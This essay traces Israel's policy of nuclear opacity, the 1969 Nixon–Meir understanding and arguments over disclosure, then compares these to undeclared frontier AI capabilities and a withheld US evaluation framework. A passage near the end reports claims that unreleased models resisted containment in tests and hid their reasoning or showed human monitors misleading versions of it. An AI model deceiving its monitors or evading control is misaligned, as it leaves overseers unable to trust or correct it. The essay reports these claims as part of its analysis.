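# Israel's nuclear opacity (amimut) as a model for undeclared frontier AI capabilities

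## What nuclear opacity is and how Israel came to it

Nuclear opacity, in Hebrew *amimut*, is Israel's policy of possessing nuclear weapons while its leaders neither confirm nor deny having them. Foreign governments and specialists take the arsenal for granted. The policy's main historian is Avner Cohen, an Israeli-American scholar who is also its best-known critic. Cohen regards amimut as "Israel's original contribution to the nuclear age", a phrase that appears in Arms Control Wonk's *Israel’s bomb*. Companies and governments with undeclared capabilities in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) may or may not be in a similar position. Judging that requires a clear account of the Israeli policy, which people often confuse with secrecy or ambiguity.

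Secrecy keeps outsiders from knowing or believing that a capability exists. Under strategic ambiguity, outsiders suspect that it exists, and the owner deliberately leaves them uncertain. Under opacity, outsiders believe in the capability, with good reason, but the owner never acknowledges it. A convincing leak ends both secrecy and ambiguity because outsiders then know the capability exists. Opacity can survive the same leak more or less intact because it never depended on their doubt. An official statement would end it, as would an act that amounts to one, such as a nuclear test.

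South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and later dismantled them, was closer to plain secrecy. Choi (2017) notes in *Opaque Nuclear Strategy* that other countries remained unsure of its status until its government announced the dismantling. Israel's posture has changed over time, but the vocabulary has not changed with it. The Hebrew word *amimut* means both "opacity" and "ambiguity", and newspapers mostly write "ambiguity". In *Wrestling With Nuclear Opacity*, Ramberg quotes Cohen's view that Israel's nuclear status "is no longer ambiguous".

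### Opaque proliferation and its seven features

Opaque proliferation means acquiring nuclear weapons without testing, declaring or openly deploying them. Benjamin Frankel, a scholar of security policy, coined the term in 1987, and Cohen and Frankel developed it fully in *Opaque nuclear proliferation* (1990). They contrasted it with the visible path that the United States took, which Choi summarizes in eight stages: a reactor and trained staff, weapon-grade material, a bomb design, a full-scale test followed by political declarations, delivery systems, a doctrine, a substantial arsenal, and procedures for handling the weapons in a crisis. An opaque state stops before the fourth stage or skips it.

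Cohen and Frankel attribute this to the norm against proliferation. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, so a state that develops them later has strong reason to be vague about it. Choi objects that the norm cannot fully explain opacity, since India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested openly, and concludes that American policy mattered most in Israel's case.

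Choi's thesis also lists the seven features that Cohen and Frankel found in opaque nuclear states. Israel fits some of them better than others.

1. They conduct no nuclear tests. Israel has never openly tested, though suspicions persist that it exploded a device over the Indian Ocean in 1979.
2. They deny possession. This is a loose fit, because Israel's standing line is to neither confirm nor deny.
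3. They make no direct nuclear threats. Israel made none in the 1973 Yom Kippur War, even as Egyptian and Syrian forces threatened it. According to Cohen and others, it did put its nuclear-capable Jericho missiles on alert, and that alarmed American officials enough to speed an airlift of conventional arms.
4. They have no military doctrine for the weapons. From outside, one can only observe that Israel publishes none. Its planners may well have one.
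5. They do not deploy the weapons. Israel has openly bought German-built submarines that can launch nuclear-armed cruise missiles, and in 2010 the London *Sunday Times* reported that some of them were off the coast of Iran. Ramberg calls this "opacity plus".
6. They allow no open debate on nuclear policy.
7. They keep the nuclear programme disconnected from other national policies, which is a wider separation than one from the ordinary armed forces.

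### Dimona and the American visits

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, started the country's nuclear programme in the 1950s. In *Israel*, Cohen (2008) traces the decision to deep anxiety about the country's long-term survival, which came from the Holocaust and from Ben-Gurion's view of the conflict with the Arab states. Esin (2020) dates the launch to 1952, when Israel set up an atomic energy commission under the chemist Ernst David Bergmann. In 1958 Israel secretly began building a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help.

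For about two years this was ordinary secrecy, with a cover story. CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel's nuclear weapons program* (2026) reports that American diplomats, including Ambassador Ogden Reid, were crossing the desert in an Israeli helicopter in early 1960 when one of them pointed to a construction site and asked what it was. Their escort, Addy Cohen of the Finance Ministry, told them it was a textile factory. By December US officials had identified the site. Cohen's answer has since become an Israeli in-joke, which relies on the audience already knowing what the site was. In a speech in July 2026, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu used "textile factory" when referring to a meeting with the head of the atomic energy commission.

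President John F. Kennedy feared a world of 20 or 30 nuclear states and pressed Israel hard. In May 1963 Ben-Gurion assured him in writing that France had helped on condition that the reactor serve only peaceful purposes, and that Israel considered itself bound by this. Kennedy did not believe him, and his administration and Lyndon Johnson's arranged for American experts to visit Dimona every year. The visitors never found the underground plant that produced bomb-grade plutonium. According to a 2024 Israeli television documentary cited by CNN, Israeli officials walled off the elevator to it before each visit.

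Deception explains only part of this. The United States had also begun to avoid asking questions before doing so became policy. After the last visit, in July 1969, the American team reported that Israeli restrictions had prevented a full examination. But its members also complained that their own government "is not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort" in which they could ask pertinent questions, according to a record made public in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006).

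According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the reactor started up in December 1963 and Israel probably had its first weapon in 1966 or 1967. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) says that Israel reached the nuclear threshold in late 1966 and decided against a test. A year later, the State Department still officially held that Israel had "not embarked on a program to produce a nuclear weapon", an assessment that some intelligence officials thought was politically biased.

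### The word "introduce"

Cohen recounts in *Israel's NC3 Profile* that since the mid-1960s Israel's leaders have declared, at first privately and then publicly, that Israel "will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East". Israel had no nuclear weapons when they first gave this pledge, so it was true on any reading. Once Israel had them, whether the pledge was true depended on what "introduce" meant.

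The meaning of "introduce" came up in November 1968, when Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, was negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets with Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador in Washington. American officials saw the sale as their last good chance to get Israel to sign the NPT. Warnke took "introduce" to mean physical possession, which included having all the components of a weapon. Rabin said that, in his personal view, a country introduces nuclear weapons only when it tests them or publicly acknowledges them. Under Rabin's definition, Israel could build any number of bombs without breaking its pledge. Warnke later told Cohen that on hearing this he realised Israel already had the bomb.

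Johnson told Warnke to back off, and in the letters that closed the sale each government reserved its own, incompatible interpretation of the pledge. This suited both governments for the moment.

### The 1969 debate and the Nixon–Meir understanding

Warnke stayed on at the Pentagon for a few weeks under Richard Nixon. On 15 February 1969 he warned the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, that the Israeli programme was "the single most dangerous phenomenon in an area dangerous enough without nuclear weapons", and urged heavy pressure on Israel, starting with an approach from the president. Laird agreed that the programme had to be stopped if at all possible. Joseph Sisco, who handled the Middle East at the State Department, was as worried as Laird but saw fewer options. He thought half-measures would be futile and an open confrontation would cause a political storm in the United States.

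In April Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered a review, National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40). He restricted it to a handful of people and excluded the arms control agency and the Atomic Energy Commission, which conducted the Dimona visits. Burr and Cohen (2014), who edited the declassified file, found that the departments agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and halt its weapons work. The State Department wanted to begin with persuasion, while the Pentagon wanted to be tough from the start. The Pentagon had leverage because Israel had not yet received the Phantoms it had bought. On 14 July David Packard, Laird's deputy, wrote that a failure to exert pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel".

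Kissinger was already considering a different aim. In a draft memorandum to Nixon from about 19 July, he wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", and that the real American aim might be to keep Israeli possession "from becoming an established international fact". The surviving file does not show whether Nixon saw the draft, but it is still the plainest statement of what opacity offered the United States. If officials could not prevent Israel from having the weapon, they could try to prevent the world from having to react to it.

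Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage, so Packard and Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, had nothing to pressure Rabin with when they met him on 29 July. They asked where Israel stood on signing the NPT, whether it would accept that non-introduction meant non-possession, and whether it would refrain from producing and deploying Jericho missiles for three years. Rabin gave no real answer to any of these questions and eventually left the matter to his prime minister, Golda Meir.

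Meir met Nixon alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969. In papers for the meeting, the State Department advised that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb". No record of the conversation has surfaced in either country, so historians have had to infer what was said from what followed. Kissinger later noted that Nixon had stressed to Meir that Israel must "make no visible introduction of nuclear weapons" and must not undertake a test programme. Cohen and Burr think it likely that Meir admitted, tacitly or outright, that Israel already had the capability, but they present this as informed speculation. The outline of the bargain is clearer. Israel would not test, declare or display its weapons, and the United States would end the visits and stop pressing it to join the NPT. Writers usually call the understanding unwritten, and Rabin describes it in his memoirs as informal and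 unrecorded. But Ramberg reports, from Cohen's 2010 book *The Worst-Kept Secret*, that Kissinger and Rabin recorded it in a document that neither government has released.

In October Rabin gave his belated replies. Asked about possession, he answered that Israel "will not become a nuclear power". Kissinger asked how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons, and Rabin said only that his government preferred its own wording. Kissinger accepted this wording anyway, telling Nixon that it was close enough to the language of the NPT to supply "a rationale for standing down". In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel did not intend to sign the treaty. Nobody told mid-level State Department officials that the argument was over, and in June an official on the Israel desk was still trying to schedule another visit to Dimona.

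American officials then began to keep the silence too. In 1975 a congressman asked the State Department what it knew about Israel's nuclear program. The CIA believed that Israel had already produced nuclear weapons, but the department would not say so, even in a classified hearing, because its officials feared that such a statement, if it leaked, "would have the effect of fact". Many people already believed that Israel had the bomb, but the department wanted to avoid official confirmation.

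### How the silence holds at home

Inside Israel, law and institutions help maintain the silence. A military censor reviews what the press publishes about the programme. The other main bodies in Ramberg's account of Cohen's book are the Israel Atomic Energy Commission, which Cohen considers "probably Israel's most secretive government agency", and a security department in the defence ministry that protects the atomic secrets. The prime minister has final authority over all nuclear matters. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, never discusses the programme, and the government does not disclose who could order the use of a weapon or what safeguards exist against unauthorised use.

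Israel's censor restricts who may make a claim about the country's nuclear weapons much more than what the public may learn. Israeli journalists have long attributed to foreign sources what they may not assert themselves. In November 2026 the news site ynet published *מבנה עגול חדש בדימונה*, an article with a foreign estimate of the number of Israeli warheads, details of missiles and submarines, and satellite photographs of new construction at Dimona. ynet told readers that the details came from an American journal and that the censor had approved them.

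Habit also sustains the policy. Cohen and Burr describe a taboo that has bound governments of both the left and the right. When a leader slips, there are few consequences. In December 2006, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert strayed from the formula and in effect confirmed the arsenal. His office denied that he had meant to do so, and the policy continued.

Opacity came under much greater strain in 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona for about nine years, gave the *Sunday Times* a detailed description of the plant. He also supplied dozens of photographs from inside it, including the underground works that the American visitors had missed. Scientists who examined the material for the newspaper judged that Israel might have 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had assumed. Before the story appeared that October, an Israeli agent lured Vanunu from London to Rome, where other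 agents seized him and shipped him to Israel. A court tried him behind closed doors, convicted him of treason and espionage in 1988 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent more than eleven of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the authorities barred him from leaving the country and restricted his contact with foreigners.

Amimut survived Vanunu's disclosure, even though prosecuting him and jailing him for 18 years was a kind of confirmation that his claims were true. Vanunu could supply evidence but could not acknowledge anything on Israel's behalf, and the closed trial let the government punish him without describing in public what he had revealed. Israel had also kept to the 1969 understanding, which ruled out tests and declarations but did not cover leaks. American officials therefore had no need to respond, and good reasons not to. If anything, Vanunu's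 photographs probably helped deterrence, since they made the arsenal more credible without harming Israel diplomatically.

### The arsenal in 2026

The best-known current estimate of Israel's arsenal is about 90 warheads. Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists published it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 10 November 2026, and it is the same as the federation's figure for 2021. They based it on estimates of Israel's plutonium, counts of the aircraft, missiles and submarines that might carry nuclear weapons, and declassified or leaked government documents.

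Israel National News' *Study* (2026) reports that Israel had accumulated perhaps 800 to 1,000 kilograms of plutonium by early 2025, enough in theory for 160 to 250 warheads at four to five kilograms each. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle estimate only 90 warheads because they think Israel holds some of the plutonium as a strategic reserve, and because a warhead is of little use without something to deliver it. They estimate that Israel has up to 50 Jericho missiles.

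The figure is less certain than its constant repetition suggests. The plutonium estimate depends on at what power the Dimona reactor has run and for how long, and nobody outside Israel knows either. Estimates that Cohen collected for his 2010 book ranged from 60 bombs to more than 400. The standard references provide little independent check. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, counts Israel without qualification among the world's nine nuclear-armed states, but Kristensen co-wrote both assessments.

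Satellite images since 2021 show the largest construction project at Dimona in decades, and images from 2026 show a round structure about as wide as the existing reactor. Its purpose is unknown, and Kristensen and Knight-Boyle stress that there is no evidence of a second reactor. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* notes that thirty Democratic members of Congress asked the State Department in May for more openness about the programme. When CNN sent questions in the autumn, a department spokesman cited a longstanding policy of not commenting on "specific platforms and postures", and the Israeli prime minister's office did not reply.

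## The dispute over whether Israel should keep its silence

Almost everyone in this dispute believes that Israel has nuclear weapons, but they disagree about what would change if its government said so. Defenders of the policy expect an admission to cause Israel trouble and add little to its safety. Avner Cohen argues that the conditions that justified the silence no longer hold, and that it now harms Israeli democracy. Louis René Beres, an American professor who has written about Israeli deterrence for decades, wants Israel to disclose selected facts about the arsenal so that its enemies are more likely to believe its threats.

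### The case for silence

Most of Israel's security establishment supports the policy, and official reviews in 2002 and 2006 both judged it a success. Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli strategist, argued in 1989 that the undeclared weapons had forced the Arab states to limit their war aims in 1973 and still deterred them from threatening Israel with total destruction. American Affairs' *The Coming Age of Nuclear Opacity* adds that Arab governments at first refused to believe that Israel had the bomb, and that opacity allowed them not to react once they could no longer doubt it. An Egyptian president can ignore a foreign estimate, but if Israel announces a bomb, he has to answer to his own public and army.

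Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, applied the same argument to the future. He told CNN in November 2026 that an Israeli announcement might increase pressure on other countries in the region to follow suit.

Israel's silence also lets the United States avoid openly breaking with its own nonproliferation policy, and American support protects Israel in return. Arab states have long lobbied the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, for a resolution requiring a comprehensive report on Israel's programme. Ze'ev Snir, a former head of Israel's atomic energy commission quoted by the Stimson Center, recalled that Israel defeated the attempt in October 2015 only because the Americans were "massively" on its side. Snir feared that losing a single vote would lead, step by step, to the Security Council.

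The claim about neighbours is the weakest part of this case. According to the Stimson Center, a wish to balance Israel's arsenal was a prime motive for nuclear efforts by Egypt in the 1960s, Libya from the 1980s and Syria early this century, although for Iran it was at most a secondary one. All of these efforts took place without any Israeli acknowledgement. A 2008 report by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, quoted by the Center for Public Integrity (2014), took no position on whether the weapons existed but said that for Israel's neighbours "this perception is more important than reality." If so, Israel's silence cannot have spared them much pressure. This leaves Kroenig with a weaker argument, that an admission could add to the pressure that belief in the weapons already creates, but nobody can say by how much.

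According to *American Affairs*, it is also highly likely that opacity made Egypt, Jordan and the Palestinians more willing to make peace. That effect is hard to separate from the effect of Israel's conventional military victories. Yair Evron, an Israeli academic who accepted the policy as the best alternative, thought that conventional deterrence had worked for Israel and nuclear deterrence had not.

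### Cohen's objection

In *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010), Cohen concedes that opacity helped to restrain Israel's enemies and let Israel and the United States avoid a confrontation in 1969. But he argues that it suited a vulnerable young state with a new and secret programme. Now that everyone believes the weapons exist, the silence hides little from Israel's enemies. It mostly constrains Israelis, who cannot properly debate what the arsenal is for, how safe an ageing reactor is, or who should be able to order a launch.

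In 1963, before Israel had a nuclear arsenal, the Israeli philosopher Yeshayahu Leibowitz wrote that the government was using the military censor to protect its own interests from the people, when the censor's job was to protect security interests from the enemy.

Cohen does not ask Israel to disarm alone. He has urged it to ratify the treaties banning nuclear tests, chemical weapons and biological weapons, which it could do without giving up opacity. In 2010 he also suggested that Israel consider a regional ban on enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and large research reactors, as part of a deal to keep Iran from getting the bomb. Such a ban would stop plutonium production at Dimona but would not affect existing warheads.

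A defender of the policy can answer the democratic complaint by conceding part of it. In *The Routinization of Nuclear Ambiguity*, a 2016 article from INSS, a security institute in Tel Aviv, Adam Raz separates factual questions about the programme from normative ones. The policy's founders wanted to keep the facts out of public view so that neighbours would have less reason to arm. "Nuclear bureaucrats" then extended the secrecy to anything connected with the subject. Raz believes Israel could reopen some issues to discussion without endangering ambiguity. This would meet part of Cohen's objection, though a serious debate about controls on the weapon would be awkward while no official may say it exists.

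Cohen also worries that Iran could copy Israel by building a bomb, or coming very close to one, while admitting nothing and letting others infer what it has. Iran would find this hard. It belongs to the NPT, which Israel never joined, and it has no equivalent of Nixon to overlook its program. The United States and Israel have been at war with it since February 2026, partly to stop it from getting a weapon. American allies are more likely to imitate Israel. *American Affairs*, which defends opacity, expects that Japan and South Korea may adopt an Israeli-style posture if they lose faith in American protection. It agrees with Cohen that other states may copy Israel but is less worried, suggesting that this might suit the United States.

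### Selective disclosure

Beres starts from a different problem, which is that enemies may be sure Israel has nuclear weapons and still doubt that it would use them. Manara Magazine (2026) describes selective disclosure as a limited, calibrated acknowledgement of capabilities, meant to make the deterrent more credible. According to JURIST's *Facing Iran and Its Proxies in the 11th Hour* (2024), its purpose would not be to "reaffirm the obvious".

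The argument matters most for non-nuclear attacks. JURIST's *Israel's Nuclear Doctrine* (2025) considers a conventional attack by Iran large enough to threaten Israel's existence. It argues that Israel could credibly threaten a nuclear response only after shifting to disclosure, because credibility depends on its "operational flexibility". An enemy who thinks Israel has only city-destroying bombs may not believe it would use one in response to conventional missiles. Evidence that Israel also has smaller weapons could make the threat more believable.

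Proposals to end Israel's nuclear silence go back decades. Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister in the 1973 war, argued afterwards for open nuclear deterrence, partly because an endless conventional arms race was too expensive. In 2003 a group of Israeli and American experts chaired by Beres advised Prime Minister Ariel Sharon to declare the arsenal if a hostile state in the region acquired nuclear weapons. Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly took a similar view in 2001, so some supporters of silence have long regarded it as conditional. In *How Israel's Shift from 'Deliberate Ambiguity' to 'Selective Disclosure'* (2026), Beres calls for an "incremental but defined end" to ambiguity without waiting for a hostile state to acquire nuclear weapons. BESA Center's *Creating Israel's National Security Strategy* (2026) points to an occasion for ending it, because a new Israeli government must now write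 a national security strategy within 150 days of taking office.

The costs of disclosure get less attention. In *Should Israel's Bomb Stay 'In the Basement'?*, Beres (2025) accepts that disclosure would bring pressure to join the NPT, but asserts that the benefits would be greater. He also doubts that disclosure would end Iran's hostility and allows that Israel might still have to launch pre-emptive strikes. Open arsenals do not reliably stop limited attacks. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, although Britain had openly tested and deployed nuclear weapons for decades. Deterrence may fail in such cases because the stakes are too small to justify nuclear use, and disclosure would not change that.

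Beres and Cohen both want Israel to say more about its nuclear weapons, Beres to adversaries such as Iran and Cohen to Israeli citizens. Disclosing warhead sizes to Iran would not tell Israeli voters who controls the warheads.

### A model of deterrence by doubt

The defenders' belief that uncertainty can be useful has a formal counterpart. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, analyse a game between A, a big power with advanced weapons, and B, a small power that starts without them. It runs in this order:

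1. A privately learns how much it would gain from attacking, an amount *a*. B privately learns whether it is a "normal" type or a "crazy" one that might share weapons with terrorists.
2. A may send B a message, which costs nothing and binds nobody.
3. B decides whether to pay *k* for a weapons programme, which succeeds with probability σ. Only B sees the result.
4. B admits or refuses inspectors. They never make mistakes about weapons, but they cannot tell whether B is crazy.
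5. A decides whether to attack.

The payoffs, before the costs of the programme and of inspections, are these:

| | B has weapons | B has no weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | A gets *a* − *c*; B gets γ − α | A gets *a*; B gets −α |
| A holds back | A gets −*d*; B gets δ | A gets 0; B gets 0 |

If A attacks, B loses α. If B is armed, it recovers γ of that by defending itself, and A loses an extra *c*. If A leaves an armed B alone, A bears a risk *d*, which is greater when B is crazy, and B gets a benefit δ, which is zero for the normal type. A can be a "dove", which never attacks, a "hawk", which always attacks, or an "opportunist", which attacks only if B is unarmed.

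If everyone can see what B has, an unarmed B faces attack from opportunists as well as hawks. Weapons would deter the opportunists, so B tries to arm unless the programme is very expensive. If B never admits inspectors, A cannot see the weapons, so having them no longer affects whether A attacks. They only reduce the harm to B if it does. If *q* is the chance of attack, the programme is worth *q*σγ to a normal B, which invests only if that exceeds *k*, so the incentive to arm is weaker than before. Meanwhile, some opportunists hold back because B might be armed, and their doubt protects B even when it is unarmed.

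The doubt must have some basis, since A would have nothing to fear if B never armed. It also requires armed states to keep quiet. Baliga and Sjöström explain that such states might do so because a crazy B values weapons more than a normal one does, so A could take a sudden revelation as a sign of craziness and attack.

Ambiguity can hurt both opportunists and B. Opportunists make mistakes, sparing some states that are unarmed and attacking others that are armed. If weapons are cheap, B probably builds them anyway, and some opportunists would be better off with inspections. If weapons cost enough that ambiguity discourages B from building them, but not so much that B would stay unarmed under inspection, every type of A gains from not knowing. B can lose because some opportunists attack it when it is armed, which they would not do if they could see its weapons. Hawks and doves never do worse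 under ambiguity, since no inspection would change what they do.

Baliga and Sjöström mention Israel as a possible example, but their other case, Saddam Hussein's Iraq, fits their model better. Saddam had no weapons of mass destruction by the late 1990s but refused to remove all doubt because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies. The United States invaded in 2003. Israel may have benefited from similar doubt in the 1960s, but little of it remains today. Hummel's *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (2015) comes a little closer to Israel's early position. It models a country facing one adversary inclined to attack if the country is weak and another inclined to pre-empt if it is strong. Both models deal with what others know and leave out official acknowledgement.

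### Why belief deters and acknowledgement costs

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how little acknowledgement adds to belief. Suppose a rival gains 4 by attacking an unarmed state and loses 12 by attacking an armed one. If it puts the chance of weapons at *p*, it expects

4(1 − *p*) − 12*p* = 4 − 16*p*.

The expected gain from attacking is positive only when *p* is below 25%. A rival that thinks there is a 10% chance of weapons expects to gain 2.4 and attacks. At 30%, it expects to lose 0.8 and does not attack, whether or not the weapons exist.

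Israel is much further along the scale. If the rival is already 95% sure, it expects to lose 11.2 by attacking. An official announcement would raise *p* to 100% and the expected loss to 12, but the rival was not going to attack anyway. The state already gets its deterrence from the rival's belief, so an announcement would only trigger any penalties that depend on it.

The same example can illustrate Beres's objection. Suppose the rival is 95% sure that Israel has nuclear weapons, but sees only a 20% chance that Israel would use them against a limited attack and expects the attack to succeed if Israel doesn't. The rival then puts the chance of nuclear retaliation at 19% and attacks. Confirming that the weapons exist would raise that estimate only to 20%. Israel would have to convince the rival that it was more willing to use them, which is why Beres wants Israel to disclose more than their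 existence.

It is unclear how large the real penalties would be. CNN mentions possible economic sanctions and arms embargoes. Brian McDonald, who called the 2026 congressional letter "reckless" in *The Times of Israel*, argued that a formal American finding would automatically trigger two laws from the 1970s, the Symington and Glenn amendments, and end nearly all American aid to Israel. "Automatically" looks too strong, because possession alone triggers neither amendment and both require a determination by the president. They mainly target unsafeguarded trade in enrichment and reprocessing technology, and nuclear explosions by states other than the recognised nuclear powers.

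An admission would still invite questions about where Israel's technology and materials came from. In the 1960s American officials found that a plant in Pennsylvania was missing hundreds of pounds of weapons-grade uranium, and some intelligence officials argued that it had gone to Israel.

In early November 2026, CNN reported that President Donald Trump had said Israel no longer needed American military aid, worth almost $4 billion, and that Washington might stop it at the end of the year. If it does, the threat of losing aid will no longer give Israel much reason to keep silent.

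### The 2026 challenge in Congress

The joint war against Iran gave members of Congress a practical reason to question the policy. In May, 30 House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio to ask about Israel's enrichment capabilities, where it produces fissile material, and whether it had told Washington its red lines for using nuclear weapons in the war (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Joaquin Castro of Texas, who led the group, considers it reckless to fight beside an ally without knowing when it would use such weapons, or what the United States would do if it did.

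The State Department's written reply told the members of Congress to ask Israel. *Castro Demands Answers from Secretary Rubio on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities*, published by Congressman Joaquin Castro's office, calls this "bizarre".

Castro put the question to Rubio in person on 3 June, according to an Al Jazeera article that the Dominican Republic Post carried as *Does Israel have nukes?* (2026). "Most of the world assesses that they do," Rubio answered, but he would not give Washington's own position and described the reticence as a feature of American foreign policy. Castro replied that Congress did not know Israel's red lines and needed the information to make decisions about the war. Rubio called the question fair and offered to answer more fully in a classified setting.

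This was unusually frank for an American secretary of state, but it did not break the policy. Rubio reported what other people believe, which opacity has always allowed. His offer also shows that Castro is asking for two things that can be granted separately. The administration could brief Congress secretly on red lines and contingency plans without publicly acknowledging anything, and Castro has said that he could accept classified answers to some questions. But he will not accept a classified answer on whether the programme exists. "That's not something that should be kept secret to the world," he told the *Inquirer*. A public answer would end the American half of the 1969 understanding.

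Castro also argues that the administration is inconsistent. He told the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* that it briefs Congress on the nuclear capabilities of North Korea, China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Iran but refuses to share even basic information about Israel. Yakın Doğu Haber's *ABD'de bir ilk* (2026) summarised the interview in November. Castro is more concerned about how Israel might use the weapons because its government includes the far-right ministers Itamar Ben-Gvir and Bezalel Smotrich. He said he was disappointed by the lack of transparency and would keep pressing for a clear answer in the next Congress, including with the powers of the majority.

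## What AI developers and governments leave undeclared, and the arguments over it

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both have unreleased models far more capable than anything they sell, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) reported their account on the news site Axios in November 2026. The sources said both companies have struggled to make these models safe enough for the public. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, meaning use within the company that developed them, and some think the companies should stop training new ones altogether.

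Neither company hides that it has such models, and both have demonstrated them through mathematics. One of Anthropic's mathematicians used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. According to Mills, an unreleased OpenAI model has also helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. The practice of demonstrating unreleased models goes back at least to the summer of 2025. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition months before its planned release.

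A mathematician can check a proof without any access to the model that wrote it, so a published proof is good evidence of the model's minimum ability. The proof gives little information about what else the model can do, such as breaking into computers, or about how the model behaves when the context suggests that nobody will check.

By publishing such results, the companies acknowledge the capability while denying outsiders access to it. This is better described as open withholding than as secrecy or opacity, since under opacity the owner never admits what it has.

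Mills's account of the companies' internal models comes closer to opacity. Her sources said the most advanced ones were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave human monitors a misleading version of it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic addressed these claims directly in its reply. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said "the hardest safety work is still ahead". But senior people at both companies talk publicly about the general danger. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Israeli officials do not speak about Dimona like this, and belief in Israel's arsenal rests on much more than anonymous sources.

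### The unpublished American framework

The US government is withholding its rules for reviewing powerful new AI models. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, asks companies to give the government previews of these models before releasing them. The White House said it had finished the framework for these previews by 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the government gets 30 days with a model, and that officials had classified the benchmarks and thresholds. The framework itself was not classified, but officials would not publish it or say who had seen it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

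Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text of the US AI evaluation framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that officials had redacted nearly all of the 132-page first response. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

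The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. The Office of the National Cyber Director had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority;
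- 28 messages to AI labs identifying "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model.

The office said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It relied partly on the exemption for classified information to withhold the framework, so either officials classified the document after August or the earlier account of it was incomplete.

This is also open withholding, but of a document. The thresholds bear more directly on capabilities because they would show the point at which officials consider a model dangerous. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

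### The cryptographic findings

In the months before December 2026, teams at Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered flaws in part of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. Both companies reported the findings to the US government and kept them from the public, which was ordinary secrecy.

It ended on 2 December with two official notices that seemed to disagree. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) quotes both. In the first, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography in use, but saw no immediate and widespread threat. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) The NSA's own notice described "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive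 information. For three days outsiders knew that somebody had found something, but could not tell how serious it was. This worked much like strategic ambiguity, although nobody seems to have planned it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a chaotic week in which cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI admitted to the findings in a joint statement. They said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies have restricted access to the findings, have not named an algorithm, and are not publishing their methods or exact discovery timelines. The Rupture Brief notes that the statement leaves open whether the findings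 affect elliptic-curve mathematics, which protects bitcoin transactions and much else. The companies have therefore disclosed that they found weaknesses but remain deliberately ambiguous about what they could break.

Anthropic was more open about another discovery. Days earlier, it had announced a theoretical attack, found by unreleased models, on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical, and Anthropic published papers on the work. On this small sample, the company appears to publish an attack only when nobody can use it.

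In most of the company cases on record, the company was open about withholding something. The record is skewed, however, because it cannot include capabilities that a company or government has kept completely secret. The evidence does not settle whether any government has built powerful AI systems of its own without declaring them.

### The case for silence

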